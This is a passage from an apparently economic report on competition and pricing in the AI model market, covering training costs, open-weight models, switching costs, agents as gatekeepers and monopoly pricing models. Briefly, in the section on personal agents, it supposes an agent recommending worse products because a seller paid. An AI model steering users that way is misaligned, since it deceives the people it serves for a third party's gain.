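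Training costs have grown fast. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects estimates of about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $60 to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and around $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) compares the industry to cloud computing, where several companies may succeed, but only if they can sustain enormous investment. Money also can't remove every obstacle quickly. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, so a newcomer that needs its own electricity supply starts well behind a company that already has one.

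A leading developer may also learn from its customers. Their use reveals where the model fails, the developer corrects the failures, and the better model attracts more customers. If this loop is strong enough, the market can tip: a small early lead grows until one supplier has nearly the whole market. Grogan thinks the text used for the first stage of training gives no developer much advantage, because most of it comes from the public internet. Any lasting advantage in data would come from data gathered from particular customers over time, such as records of how an insurer's staff correct the model's handling of claims.

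Two things weaken this loop. The ten-thousandth report of the same error teaches a developer much less than the first. Many business contracts also forbid developers to train on the customer's data, so a developer may handle an insurer's claims for years without being allowed to learn from them directly.

A newer reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI is speeding up AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to customers.

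OpenAI also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). The data cover one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into more useful work. Still, researchers would normally have expected progress to slow down.

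The leading laboratory won't necessarily pull away for good just because its AI starts to speed up its research. If a second laboratory is on exactly the same path but six months behind, it gets the same boost six months later, and the lag stays at six months.

The difference in capability that a six-month lag represents is growing. If capability doubles every year, a laboratory six months behind has a model about 71% as capable as the leader's. If it doubles every three months, the follower's model is only 25% as capable. Measured by pretraining loss at METR's faster rate, six months now bring as much progress as three and a half years did before. Customers who were happy with a months-old model a few years ago may find it much harder to accept one now.

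The lag itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower won't get later. The leader might have more compute, or keep its best model for its own researchers while rivals can buy only an older one. The lag can also shrink, because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover.

### How rivals catch up

GPT-4's early lead is the best-known example. By November 2024, about twenty months after its release, 16 laboratories had overtaken the original model. During that time, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92%, or about 78% a year, according to Korinek and Vipra. It also released seven updates, some shortly after a competitor had taken first place in the rankings. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Competition forced OpenAI to keep improving, even though it still had far more users and revenue than any rival.

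This history only partly supports the optimists, because the frontier had advanced in the meantime. In the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used, OpenAI's newest model scored 154 points above the original GPT-4, which means people would have preferred its answer about 71% of the time. xAI's rapid rise shows that a newcomer with Musk's money could enter the market in 2023, but it doesn't show that an ordinary start-up could.

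Imitation is cheaper than discovery because laboratories publish some of their methods and engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. A developer can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Grogan's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. DeepSeek kept its costs down partly by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. It described its methods in public reports.

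Grogan concludes that training large models "is not a durable competitive moat". He contrasts DeepSeek's reported training cost of under $6 million with a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that frontier training would cost $5 to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But the $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not earlier research, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek showed that followers can get close to the frontier for much less than the leader spent, but not that anyone can reach it for $6 million.

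Grogan also argued in March 2026 that larger training runs were producing smaller and smaller gains. OpenAI's record since early 2026 is evidence against this. His argument about imitation doesn't depend on shrinking gains, because rivals can also copy the methods behind a sudden improvement, though they may need a lot of compute to use them.

Open-weight releases make catching up easier for everyone. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and any company with enough compute can sell access to the model. The price of access therefore falls towards the cost of running the model. This also limits what closed developers can charge for work that the open model does equally well.

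Whether developers will keep publishing their best models is less certain. Meta's first Llama model was well behind the frontier when Meta made it public. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving the model away cost it little, and that a latecomer had few other ways to get noticed. A developer that catches up and can sell access at a good price has less reason to publish. Customers who rely on open models therefore depend partly on there always being a developer that is behind and wants attention.

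### The gap between open and closed models

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models by how many months ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch expected the gap to close quickly.

The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed but not closed. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed models on sale, and further behind the models that the leading laboratories keep for themselves. A model from earlier in the year may be adequate for a business whose work hasn't changed much, but a gap of a few months may still matter a great deal to a drug company, especially if progress is speeding up.

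American chip policy could widen the gap again. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The government can still grant licences, so the rule's effect will depend on how officials handle applications.

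Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. If each new Moonshot model is three months behind the frontier at release, then with a release every six months, its newest model would be three to nine months behind, or six on average. With a release every twelve months, it would be three to fifteen months behind, or nine on average. This assumes that each new model is as close to the frontier at release as it would have been without the rule. With less compute, it might well be further behind.

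The rule could therefore also affect customers outside China, because slowing Chinese developers would weaken the main source of open-weight competition for American companies. The models those developers have already published will stay available but become outdated. The effect may not be large, however. Funcas noted in July 2026 that Chinese companies were advancing rapidly despite earlier restrictions, and limits on chips gave DeepSeek and others a strong incentive to use compute more efficiently.

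### Four ways the market could develop

Because it is uncertain how the AI market will develop, *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in whether AI models become interchangeable and in how much money it takes to build a competitive model.

| | Cheap to build a competitive model | Expensive to build one |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: value moves to applications and to companies with access to customers | *Brent Crude AI*: value concentrates in computing infrastructure |
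| **Models differ** | *Specialized Frontiers*: companies with proprietary data and close ties to an industry do well | *Big AI*: a few frontier laboratories earn high profits |

In Generic AI, models become like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as crude oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to build them. Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the frontier laboratories' high valuations. Europe, his main concern, would do best with Specialized Frontiers, because its industrial companies have data and expertise that a general model lacks.

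The current market for frontier models belongs in the right-hand column, since building one costs billions of dollars. Its row depends on the customer. Much of OpenRouter's traffic has moved to cheap Chinese models, as one would expect if models were interchangeable. But many customers still pay several times as much for the best closed models, which they wouldn't do if they saw no difference.

If that premium disappears while frontier models remain expensive to build, the market is moving towards Brent Crude AI. Big AI becomes more likely if the premium persists and fewer laboratories can afford each new generation. The optimists' case looks strongest if small teams start building models that demanding customers choose over the leaders' models, because that would mean the cost of entry has also fallen.

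Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing to do well in all four cases. That fits Akimitsu's finding that these layers are more concentrated than models. So even if competition among models is fierce, some companies in the supply chain may still have a lot of power.

### What a bust could do

Any of these markets could change suddenly if investors stopped paying for growth. Wheeler argues that a bust could leave the dominant companies even stronger, and the four firms from the start of this section show how. Suppose they have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the two smallest depend on investors to cover their losses. When the money runs out, the largest firm buys the smallest, which raises the index from 3,000 to 3,800. Then the firm with 20% closes. If its customers move to the two survivors in proportion to their size, the shares become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the index rises to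 about 5,300 without either survivor having to improve its product.

The AI companies likely to survive are those with other income. Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue, while a developer that sells only AI must rely on those sales when its investors leave. Cloud companies are also well placed to buy struggling developers, since they already own shares in some developers and run their models.

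A bust would also help some newcomers, because chips and data-centre space would become cheaper and engineers would be looking for work. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be the "stranded assets" of an AI bust, still useful and left behind for others to build on. But it doubts that the benefits would spread as widely as they did after earlier infrastructure booms, because the conditions that helped then are missing now. AI chips also lose much of their value within a few years, whereas a bankrupt railway's tracks could carry trains for decades.

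Wheeler wants regulators to act before a bust. Once a developer is running out of money, blocking its sale to a dominant company may cause it to close. For this reason, American merger law can permit the purchase of a failing firm unless a less harmful buyer is available. Such a buyer may not exist in a market where only three or four companies can afford to run a frontier laboratory.

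## Testing whether customers can do without a supplier

Even if a bust left only two or three AI developers, none would have much power over a customer who could quickly replace it. Market shares don't show whether a customer can do this. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared different kinds of work on OpenRouter and found that translation was the most concentrated. Its HHI was close to 8,000, which implies that one developer typically had around 80 to 90% of the usage. But customers also used the least capable models for translation, and paid only about $0.17 per million tokens of input. If the leading model had disappeared, many others could probably have done the work.

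Even a developer with 1% of the market can be indispensable to a few customers. Suppose it makes the only model that a regulator has approved for reading a certain kind of heart scan. A hospital that no longer employs anyone who can read those scans would depend completely on that developer.

### Testing one task at a time

Because the answer depends on the task, a customer or an official can test for indispensability in four steps:

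1. Name the task. "Drafting discharge summaries" is specific enough to test, while "using AI" is not.
2. List the alternatives, including rival models, older models, open-weight models and human staff.
3. Work out what each switch would cost and how long it would take.
4. Ask what the customer would lose if the supplier withdrew tomorrow.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft 50,000 discharge summaries a year. The yearly costs below are invented and include the time doctors spend correcting the drafts.

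| Option | Cost per year | Cost of moving | Time to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | $500,000 | – | – |
| Older model from the same supplier | $560,000 | $30,000 | 2 weeks |
| Rival's closed model | $500,000 | $300,000 | 4 months |
| Open-weight model on rented computers | $550,000 | $600,000 | 8 months |
| Doctors write the summaries | $1,875,000 | none | none |

The older model offers little protection, because the same supplier sets its price and can also withdraw it. The hospital's best alternative is the rival's model. If the hospital spreads the cost of moving over three years, the rival's model costs $600,000 a year, so the present supplier can raise its yearly bill by up to $100,000 before the hospital would save money by leaving.

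A sudden withdrawal would hurt much more. Doctors would have to write the summaries for four months while the hospital moved to the rival. At 15 minutes each, that is about 4,200 hours, or $625,000 at $150 an hour, which is more than the AI costs in a year. The work would take six or seven full-time doctors, whom the hospital may no longer have. The longer an organisation relies on AI, the harder it is to go back to having people do the work, because staff leave or lose practice.

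A contract that guaranteed four months' notice would let the hospital move in time. The hospital could also pay the $300,000 in advance to test and approve the rival's model, which would protect it against price rises too. Customers outside the United States had reason to consider such precautions in June 2026, when American export controls cut them off from Anthropic's best models for a few weeks.

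### Whether a price rise would pay

Competition authorities use the hypothetical monopolist test to ask a similar question about whole markets. They imagine that one company controls a group of products, such as all frontier models, and ask whether it would profit from a small price rise, usually 5 or 10%. If it would lose too many customers, they add the next-best substitute, such as slightly older models, and repeat the test. The relevant market is the smallest group of products for which the price rise would be profitable.

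The rise pays if the company loses a smaller fraction of its sales than the critical loss:

critical loss = X / (X + M)

Here X is the price rise and M is the margin, which is the price minus the marginal cost. Both are percentages of the old price. Suppose 100 customers each pay $10 for something that costs $4 to supply. The margin is 60%, and the company earns $600 towards its fixed costs and profit. If it raises the price to $11, it earns $7 from each remaining customer. The company then earns $602 if 86 customers stay, but only $595 if 85 stay. The formula gives a critical loss of 10 / (10 + 60), or 14.3%.

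With a 90% margin, the critical loss is only 10%, meaning that the price increase becomes unprofitable if the company loses more than 10% of its sales. A high margin doesn't necessarily protect customers from price increases, though, since companies often have high margins because few customers leave when they raise prices.

If a developer with a 60% margin has already chosen its most profitable price, it would lose about 1.67% of its sales by raising that price 1% (1 / 0.6). A 10% rise would lose it about 16.7% of sales, which is more than the break-even loss of 14.3%, so it wouldn't raise the price alone. A monopolist that owned every frontier model would keep the customers who switched from one frontier model to another. If more than a seventh of the customers leaving a model switched this way, the monopolist would lose less than 14.3% and the rise would be profitable.

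The test can mislead when prices are already monopolistic. Suppose the bridge owner has raised the toll to $5.90, just below the ferry's $6. Raising it another 10% would send everyone to the ferry, so the bridge appears to face strong competition, even though travellers switch only when the toll is about six times the $1 needed to cover the bridge's costs. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court counted other wrapping materials as competitors of du Pont's cellophane. An authority can avoid it by starting from an estimate of the competitive price. That also helps when investors are subsidising prices, since a rise that only brings the price up to cost isn't a sign of market power.

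Rapid improvement causes a different problem. The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. If the price fell steadily, it dropped 25% a month, so a 10% price rise would reverse only about ten days of decline. A developer with market power might do more harm by delaying improvements than by raising its prices.

Developers of closed models rarely change their prices after launch. The usage-weighted chance of a price change in a given week was 0.9% for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. For closed models, an authority could instead ask whether customers would leave if the next version arrived three months late.

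### How customers have behaved

Demirer and colleagues estimated how customers respond to price by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model. Because the model is identical, its quality can't explain why one company gets more business than another. After adjusting for speed and other differences in service, they estimated an elasticity of −1.11, which means a company charging 10% more had about 10% less usage.

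Comparing different models without adjusting for quality gave an estimate of only −0.55. Better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides part of the effect of price. The same problem affects *State of AI*'s finding that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage, so that figure is weak evidence that customers cannot leave.

Even a 10% loss is surprisingly small when another company offers the same model through the same website. With a 60% margin, a 10% price rise would be profitable. But customers may need longer to react than these day-to-day comparisons allow, and OpenRouter's software chooses the company for some customers. The estimate also can't show how many customers would leave a closed model, because a closed developer usually sets one price wherever its model is sold.

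Over several months, customers' choices change far more. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. Open models had only about a quarter of usage in December, although they cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Much of the later growth in their share probably came from new work rather than customers moving existing work, since usage of the leading American models was still rising.

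New releases give a better idea of what happens to existing work. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose. Usage of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Customers switched models quickly but stayed with the same developer. Demirer and colleagues looked at only about 20 days before and after the release, so they would have missed slower moves between developers.

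In Demirer and colleagues' data on firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025, the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Most of these firms still gave more than 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. A firm that has tried a second model is probably better prepared for a supplier's withdrawal than one that hasn't. However, nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the second model often had the same supplier as the first. Some firms may also have bought models elsewhere, which Azure's data would not show.

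Both sets of data leave out many customers. According to Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, and many of its customers are start-ups. A bank that spent a year approving its supplier might behave very differently from a start-up.

### What makes leaving expensive

Some of the difficulty of leaving an AI system comes from what it has stored about its user. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an opinion on AI agents that drew on about 40 responses to a public consultation. Someone who changes agents can lose past conversations and saved instructions, and the new agent's answers will be less useful without them.

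In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that reduces this loss. The user asks the old agent to write down what it knows about them, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France that spring. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that a supplier could block such requests, and that the tools work only for a complete move. The tools don't keep two agents up to date for someone who wants to use both.

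Replacing the connections around a model can cost a business more than replacing the model itself. An agent that handles invoices may need access to email, a supplier database and the accounting system, with different permissions for each. A common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets different agents use some of the same connections, but one respondent told the French authority that the standard still changed often and that managing permissions remained difficult. Rivals also often get less access to an office suite than the owner's built-in agent, so a rival with a better model may still do the job worse.

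Security rules can limit a customer's alternatives before it compares prices. In June 2026 neither OVH nor Scaleway, two French cloud companies, offered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. A ministry that allowed only these two clouds could not use those three models, but it could still use several open-weight models and, through Scaleway, Mistral's closed model. Its choice of models would depend much more on its own security rules than on the American developers' share of the world market.

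Long cloud contracts also favour existing suppliers. Suppose a company has committed to spend another $4 million with its cloud provider by the end of next year, but expects to need only $3 million of ordinary computing. It can buy up to $1 million of AI through that cloud with money it owes anyway. A rival that sells only through another cloud would have to offer something much better, because even a 50% discount would leave the customer paying extra. This advantage disappears when the commitment ends, so whether a customer switches can depend as much on the expiry date as on the price.

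Cloud marketplaces make it easier to change models, but customers still depend on the cloud company. Amazon's Bedrock service offers more than 100 models. Veolia, a French water and waste company, reportedly uses nearly all of the general-purpose ones for jobs such as translation and answering staff questions. Veolia could quickly try another developer's models if one developer withdrew, but losing access to Bedrock would mean replacing many models at once.

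Staying with a supplier can be expensive too. Brookings reports that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the connections to GPT-3.5. An older closed model is a reliable alternative only while its developer keeps it running. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using the same version for years if it has the computers and staff to run it.

### Personal agents between buyers and sellers

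Unlike the hospital in the earlier example, which buys AI for its own use, a shoe shop may depend on an AI agent it has never bought, because its customers use the agent to choose shoes. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for the general public since mid-2026. The companies hope people will use these agents for shopping, news, travel and government services instead of visiting dozens of websites and apps.

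The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville's argument in the report starts with defaults, because large technology companies can put their agents into products that people already use. He counts 29 Google products linked to Google's assistant and 18 Microsoft products linked to Microsoft's. Once an agent has enough users, its owner could rank sellers by what they pay, charge them excessive commissions, or use what it knows about buyers to set higher prices for those who would pay more.

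*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicted that the first successful agents would probably belong to companies that run platforms or want to, and would follow those companies' business logic. But it described agents as a major opportunity for newcomers to displace the existing platforms. If that happened, sellers might be just as dependent on the newcomers as they had been on the old platforms.

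The evidence on how much defaults matter is mixed. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android, which runs on more than seven in ten smartphones in France, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, which has about three billion users worldwide. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, a figure btw.media attributes to Sensor Tower data. OpenAI and Anthropic reached this position without a popular phone system or messaging service, while Meta and Microsoft remained outside the top three.

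Defaults are therefore not decisive, at least for the chatbots and early agents people were using in May. They may matter more for newer agents that need access to a person's calendar, messages and payment details. According to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?*, European rules already require the largest phone platforms to let users uninstall a preinstalled agent unless it is essential to the device.

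Colville accepts that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents. The French authority found that many people use several, partly because the basic versions are free. Leaving an agent such as ChatGPT also doesn't cut people off from their friends, as leaving a social network can, so they can switch without persuading anyone else to join them.

But having several agents doesn't necessarily help the shoe shop. Suppose it earns $30 on each pair before paying any commission, and 100 customers each buy a pair through one agent. If none of them would find the shop any other way, it is better off paying any commission below $30 than refusing. If 50 would still find it through another agent or its own website, it would earn $1,500 by refusing, so it would accept a commission of at most $15 a pair, which leaves it the same $1,500 from 100 sales.

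The highest commission an agent can charge a shop therefore depends on how many people would make that purchase another way. Someone who has three agents but always buys shoes through the same one gives the shop no other way to reach them. An agent with only 5% of all users can be a gatekeeper to those users if they buy everything through it.

Competition between agents also works better against problems that users can see. Users will notice if an agent books the wrong flight, and may switch to another agent. They are much less likely to notice that it recommended a worse pair of shoes because the seller paid. Using several agents would help only if people gave them the same shopping task and compared the answers, which would remove much of the convenience of using an agent. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that agents should either work for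 their users or make clear when they are working for a company.

Agents still bring most shops few of their customers. The French authority reports that they send less than 5% of the traffic to French shopping sites but could send nearly 25% by 2030. Suppose a shop has sales of $1 million, earns 30% on them before fixed costs, and makes a profit of $50,000 after those costs. If one agent brought 2.5% of its sales, losing those sales would reduce profit by $7,500, but at 12.5% the loss would be $37,500, or three quarters of the shop's profit.

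## Working out how much an owner can charge

The most an AI supplier can charge depends on the customer's outside option, just as the ferry limited the toll on the bridge.

### One buyer and two kinds of fee

Suppose a company pays people $40 an hour to process invoices, for 10,000 hours a year. An AI model can do an hour's worth of that work for $2, which covers all its owner's costs. If many developers sell equally good models, competition brings the price down to about $2, and the company saves about $38 an hour. If only one developer has such a model, it can charge just under $40 and take almost the whole saving.

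That ceiling falls if many companies buy the AI. The people who used to process invoices then compete for other jobs, and their wage drops, say to $30. Any company could hire them back at that wage, so none will pay more than $30 for the AI. A retraining programme that raised these workers' wages would also raise the ceiling, unless something else held the price down.

So far the owner has charged only a usage fee, a price for each unit of AI. Suppose the government caps that fee at $10. The company now saves $20 on each of its 10,000 hours, so the owner can also charge an access fee, a fixed price for any use of the AI, of up to $200,000 a year. If the owner charges the full $200,000, the company still pays $300,000 in total. The cap also makes it worthwhile for the company to use AI for extra work worth between $10 and $30 an hour, but the owner can raise the access fee to take that gain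 too.

An access fee deters small customers most. A rival with 1,000 hours of invoice work would save only $20,000, so it would not pay a $200,000 fee. If the owner has to charge everyone the same access fee, it must choose between a lower fee and fewer customers.

### When every firm in an industry buys AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine a country that imports all its AI from one foreign company. The country has two sectors, neither of which trades abroad. One, such as care work, employs skilled and unskilled workers and doesn't use AI. The other, such as business services, consists of many firms selling slightly different products. New firms enter until profits just cover two fixed costs: a domestic licence fee, which goes to the country's households, and the AI owner's access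 fee, which goes abroad.

Without AI, firms in business services need both skilled and unskilled workers. A firm that adopts AI still needs some skilled workers but no unskilled ones. The unskilled workers all move into care, where each additional worker adds less than the one before, so their wages fall.

Each firm decides whether to adopt AI by comparing its profits with and without it, given that its rivals have adopted. The highest fees at which every firm still adopts make up what Athey and Scott Morton call the adoption frontier:

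highest usage fee = *C* × (*F* / (*F* + *A*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)) − *S*

*C* is the cost of producing one unit without AI, at the lower wages that result when all other firms adopt it. *F* is the licence fee, *A* is the access fee, and *S* is the cost of the skilled labour a firm with AI still needs per unit. The elasticity *σ* measures how readily customers switch between firms. If *σ* is 3, a firm that raises its price by 1% loses about 3% of its sales.

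Suppose *C* is $30, *S* is $5, *F* is $100,000 and *σ* is 3. With no access fee, the highest usage fee is $30 − $5 = $25. With an access fee *A* of $300,000, *F* / (*F* + *A*) is one quarter. Its square root is one half, so the highest usage fee is ($30 × ½) − $5 = $10.

The limit falls this far because, when *σ* is 3, a firm that halves its unit cost earns four times as much before fixed costs. At a usage fee of $10, a firm with AI has a unit cost of $15 and earns $400,000, just enough to cover the licence and the access fee. A firm without AI has a unit cost of $30 and earns $100,000, just enough to cover the licence. The table shows three points on this frontier, starting from 100 firms and assuming wages and national income stay the same.

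| Usage fee | Access fee | Unit cost with AI | Firms that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | $30 | 100 |
| $15 | $125,000 | $20 | 44 |
| $10 | $300,000 | $15 | 25 |

If a regulator caps only the usage fee, the owner can move to a lower row of the table. Each product becomes cheaper, but customers have fewer products to choose from. In Athey and Scott Morton's equations, these two effects exactly cancel along the frontier, so customers are no better off in the bottom row than in the top one. They therefore argue that effective regulation has to cover both fees.

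Textbook pricing theory usually treats the number of buyers as fixed. In that case, an owner does best by selling each unit at cost and making its profit from an access fee. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a higher access fee drives some buyers out of business, so the owner typically charges both an access fee and a per-unit fee above cost. It usually sets these fees as high as the frontier allows. But high fees reduce the country's income, and therefore how much people spend on business services. If that effect is strong enough, the owner makes more money by charging less.

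### How displaced workers can lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton show that AI can cause "double harm" to the workers it displaces, who lose first when it arrives and again when its owner raises the price. Economists usually expect the opposite effect from a price increase, because it gives employers a reason to hire displaced workers back.

Suppose a worker's hourly wage falls from $40 to $30 when AI arrives, but cheap AI also reduces the cost of living by 20%. The new wage buys what $37.50 used to buy, so the worker has lost $2.50 an hour in purchasing power. If the AI's owner then raises its fees, and the cost of living is only 10% lower than before AI, the same $30 buys what $33.33 used to buy. The worker's old job doesn't come back, because AI is still slightly cheaper than a person.

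In the two-sector economy, double harm is most likely under these conditions:

1. Wages of displaced workers fall by more than the cost of living when AI arrives.
2. Firms use AI for the whole job or not at all, so a moderate price rise doesn't bring any jobs back.
3. People spend a substantial part of their income on products made with AI.
4. Skilled and unskilled workers can easily replace each other in the sector that doesn't use AI.

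The fourth condition matters because a higher usage fee shrinks business services, and some skilled workers then move into care. If a care home needs one nurse for every three assistants, more nurses increase the demand for assistants, and unskilled wages may rise enough to make up for higher prices. If nurses and assistants can do each other's jobs, the assistants get no such benefit, and both groups lose purchasing power.

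Double harm is harder to produce in a simpler version where the country trades both kinds of product at world prices. It occurs there only if the AI-using industry changes its mix of workers twice as AI gets cheaper, first replacing mainly unskilled workers and later many of the skilled ones as well. Athey and Scott Morton describe their models as deliberately stylised, and they don't estimate how many workers in any real country meet the conditions.

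### Whether the profits leave the country

The invoice example shows why the owner's location matters. If a foreign owner charges $30 an hour, the company saves $100,000 a year on its old wage bill of $400,000. But the displaced workers earn $100,000 less in their new jobs, so the country as a whole gains nothing. The owner makes $280,000 after costs of $20,000.

If the owner's shareholders live in the country, that $280,000 is part of national income, though the workers are still $100,000 worse off. If competition brings the price down to $2, the company saves $380,000. After subtracting the workers' losses, the country gains $280,000, even if every supplier is foreign.

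Athey and Scott Morton's finding that AI can leave a whole country poorer depends on profits going abroad, or at least not coming back to its population. They break down the change in living standards as follows:

living standards after AI / before = (*C*₀/*C*₁)^*α* × (*F* / (*F* + *A*))^(*α*/(*σ* − 1)) × (*Y*₁/*Y*₀)^(1 + *α*/(*σ* − 1))

The first part reflects lower production costs, the second the loss of choice caused by the access fee, and the third the change in national income after payments to the foreign owner. *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the unit costs before and after AI, *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are national income relative to prices in care, and *α* is the share of spending that goes to business services.

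Suppose that share is one half, *σ* is 3, AI lowers the unit cost from $40 to $30, and there is no access fee. Lower costs alone would raise living standards by about 15%. People are still 1.2% better off if national income falls by 10%, but they are 5.8% worse off if it falls by 15%.

If the owner were domestic, the country would avoid most of the loss of national income, but not the other damage. Usage fees would still raise firms' costs, access fees would still reduce the number of firms, and displaced workers would still earn less. Athey and Scott Morton point out that assuming a foreign owner can also be a useful approximation for a country whose own AI profits reach few of its residents. Most of the rent a French hospital pays an American developer leaves France. Most of the rent an American hospital pays probably stays in the United States, but that doesn't help a displaced clerk who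 owns no shares.

Importing AI could also weaken a country's bargaining position over time. If its firms lose the skills and suppliers needed to do the work without AI, the foreign owner can charge more when the contract is renewed. The hospital whose doctors no longer write discharge summaries is a small example.

### Why monopoly can protect some wages

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about displaced workers. In its model, people inside the country build the AI. "Substitutable" workers, such as translators or routine coders, do jobs that AI can also do. "Complementary" workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and teachers, neither does work that AI can do nor builds AI, and it earns a constant share of output.

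Firms can mix AI and substitutable workers in any proportion. While firms use both, a given amount of work must cost the same from either, because otherwise they would use only the cheaper one. When AI gets cheaper, the wages of substitutable workers fall too. A monopolist that keeps AI expensive slows its adoption and keeps those wages higher than they would be under competition.

The table below applies Jackson and Kanik's equations to a simple case from several of their illustrations. The case leaves out the third group. The other two, complementary and substitutable workers, are equally large and each earn half of total output before AI. Only complementary workers can build AI, and the AI that one of them builds does the work of four substitutable workers.

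| | Before AI | AI with competition | AI with a monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Pay of substitutable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Pay of complementary workers | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI owner's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Substitutable workers lose half their pay under competition but only about 30% under monopoly. Complementary workers do much worse under monopoly, because the owner hires fewer than half as many of them to build AI. As the only employer of AI builders, the owner also has a reason to limit hiring, since hiring more of them would raise their pay. Total output rises by 19% under monopoly, compared with 25% under competition. Jackson and Kanik find that competition could still leave every worker better off if the government redistributed the larger output.

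The disagreement with Athey and Scott Morton comes mainly from what employers do when AI becomes more expensive. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a higher price immediately brings some work back to people, whereas in Athey and Scott Morton's, firms that have adopted AI don't rehire anyone until the price reaches the adoption frontier. The disagreement isn't about whether prices have been taken into account, since Jackson and Kanik already measure wages by what they can buy.

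Monopoly looks worse in Athey and Scott Morton's model for two other reasons. The owner's profits go abroad, whereas Jackson and Kanik count them as domestic income. The owner can also charge an access fee that drives firms out of business, whereas Jackson and Kanik's monopolist charges a single price per unit and sells to an industry that makes one product.

The better account probably depends on the job. A translation agency that sends each document either to AI or to a freelancer can shift work between them within a day, as in Jackson and Kanik's model. An insurer that has closed its claims department and rebuilt its software around AI is more like a firm in Athey and Scott Morton's. An official could tell the two cases apart by asking whether employers would hire people back if AI cost 20% more.

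### What a socially minded owner would charge

An owner doesn't have to charge as much as it can. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have a social mission, and Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, work out how a company with such a mission should set its prices. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) They start from Lerner's rule, the usual formula for a monopolist's most profitable price, and add one term:

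(price − marginal cost) / price = *M* / *ε*

The elasticity *ε* is the percentage of sales that the owner loses when it raises its price by 1%. *M* is 1 for an owner that cares only about profit. It is 0 for an owner that cares only about making the economy as productive as possible, and therefore sells at marginal cost. Concern about disrupting workers' lives raises *M*, because a higher price slows the spread of AI.

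Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the cost of a worker. If the worker costs $40 an hour and the AI costs $20, an owner interested only in profit would charge about $26.40 at first. In the long run, the owner would charge $30, because workers would move to other jobs and stop competing with the AI. An owner willing to give up $1 of profit for every $2 of benefit to the economy would charge about $23 at first and $24 in the long run.

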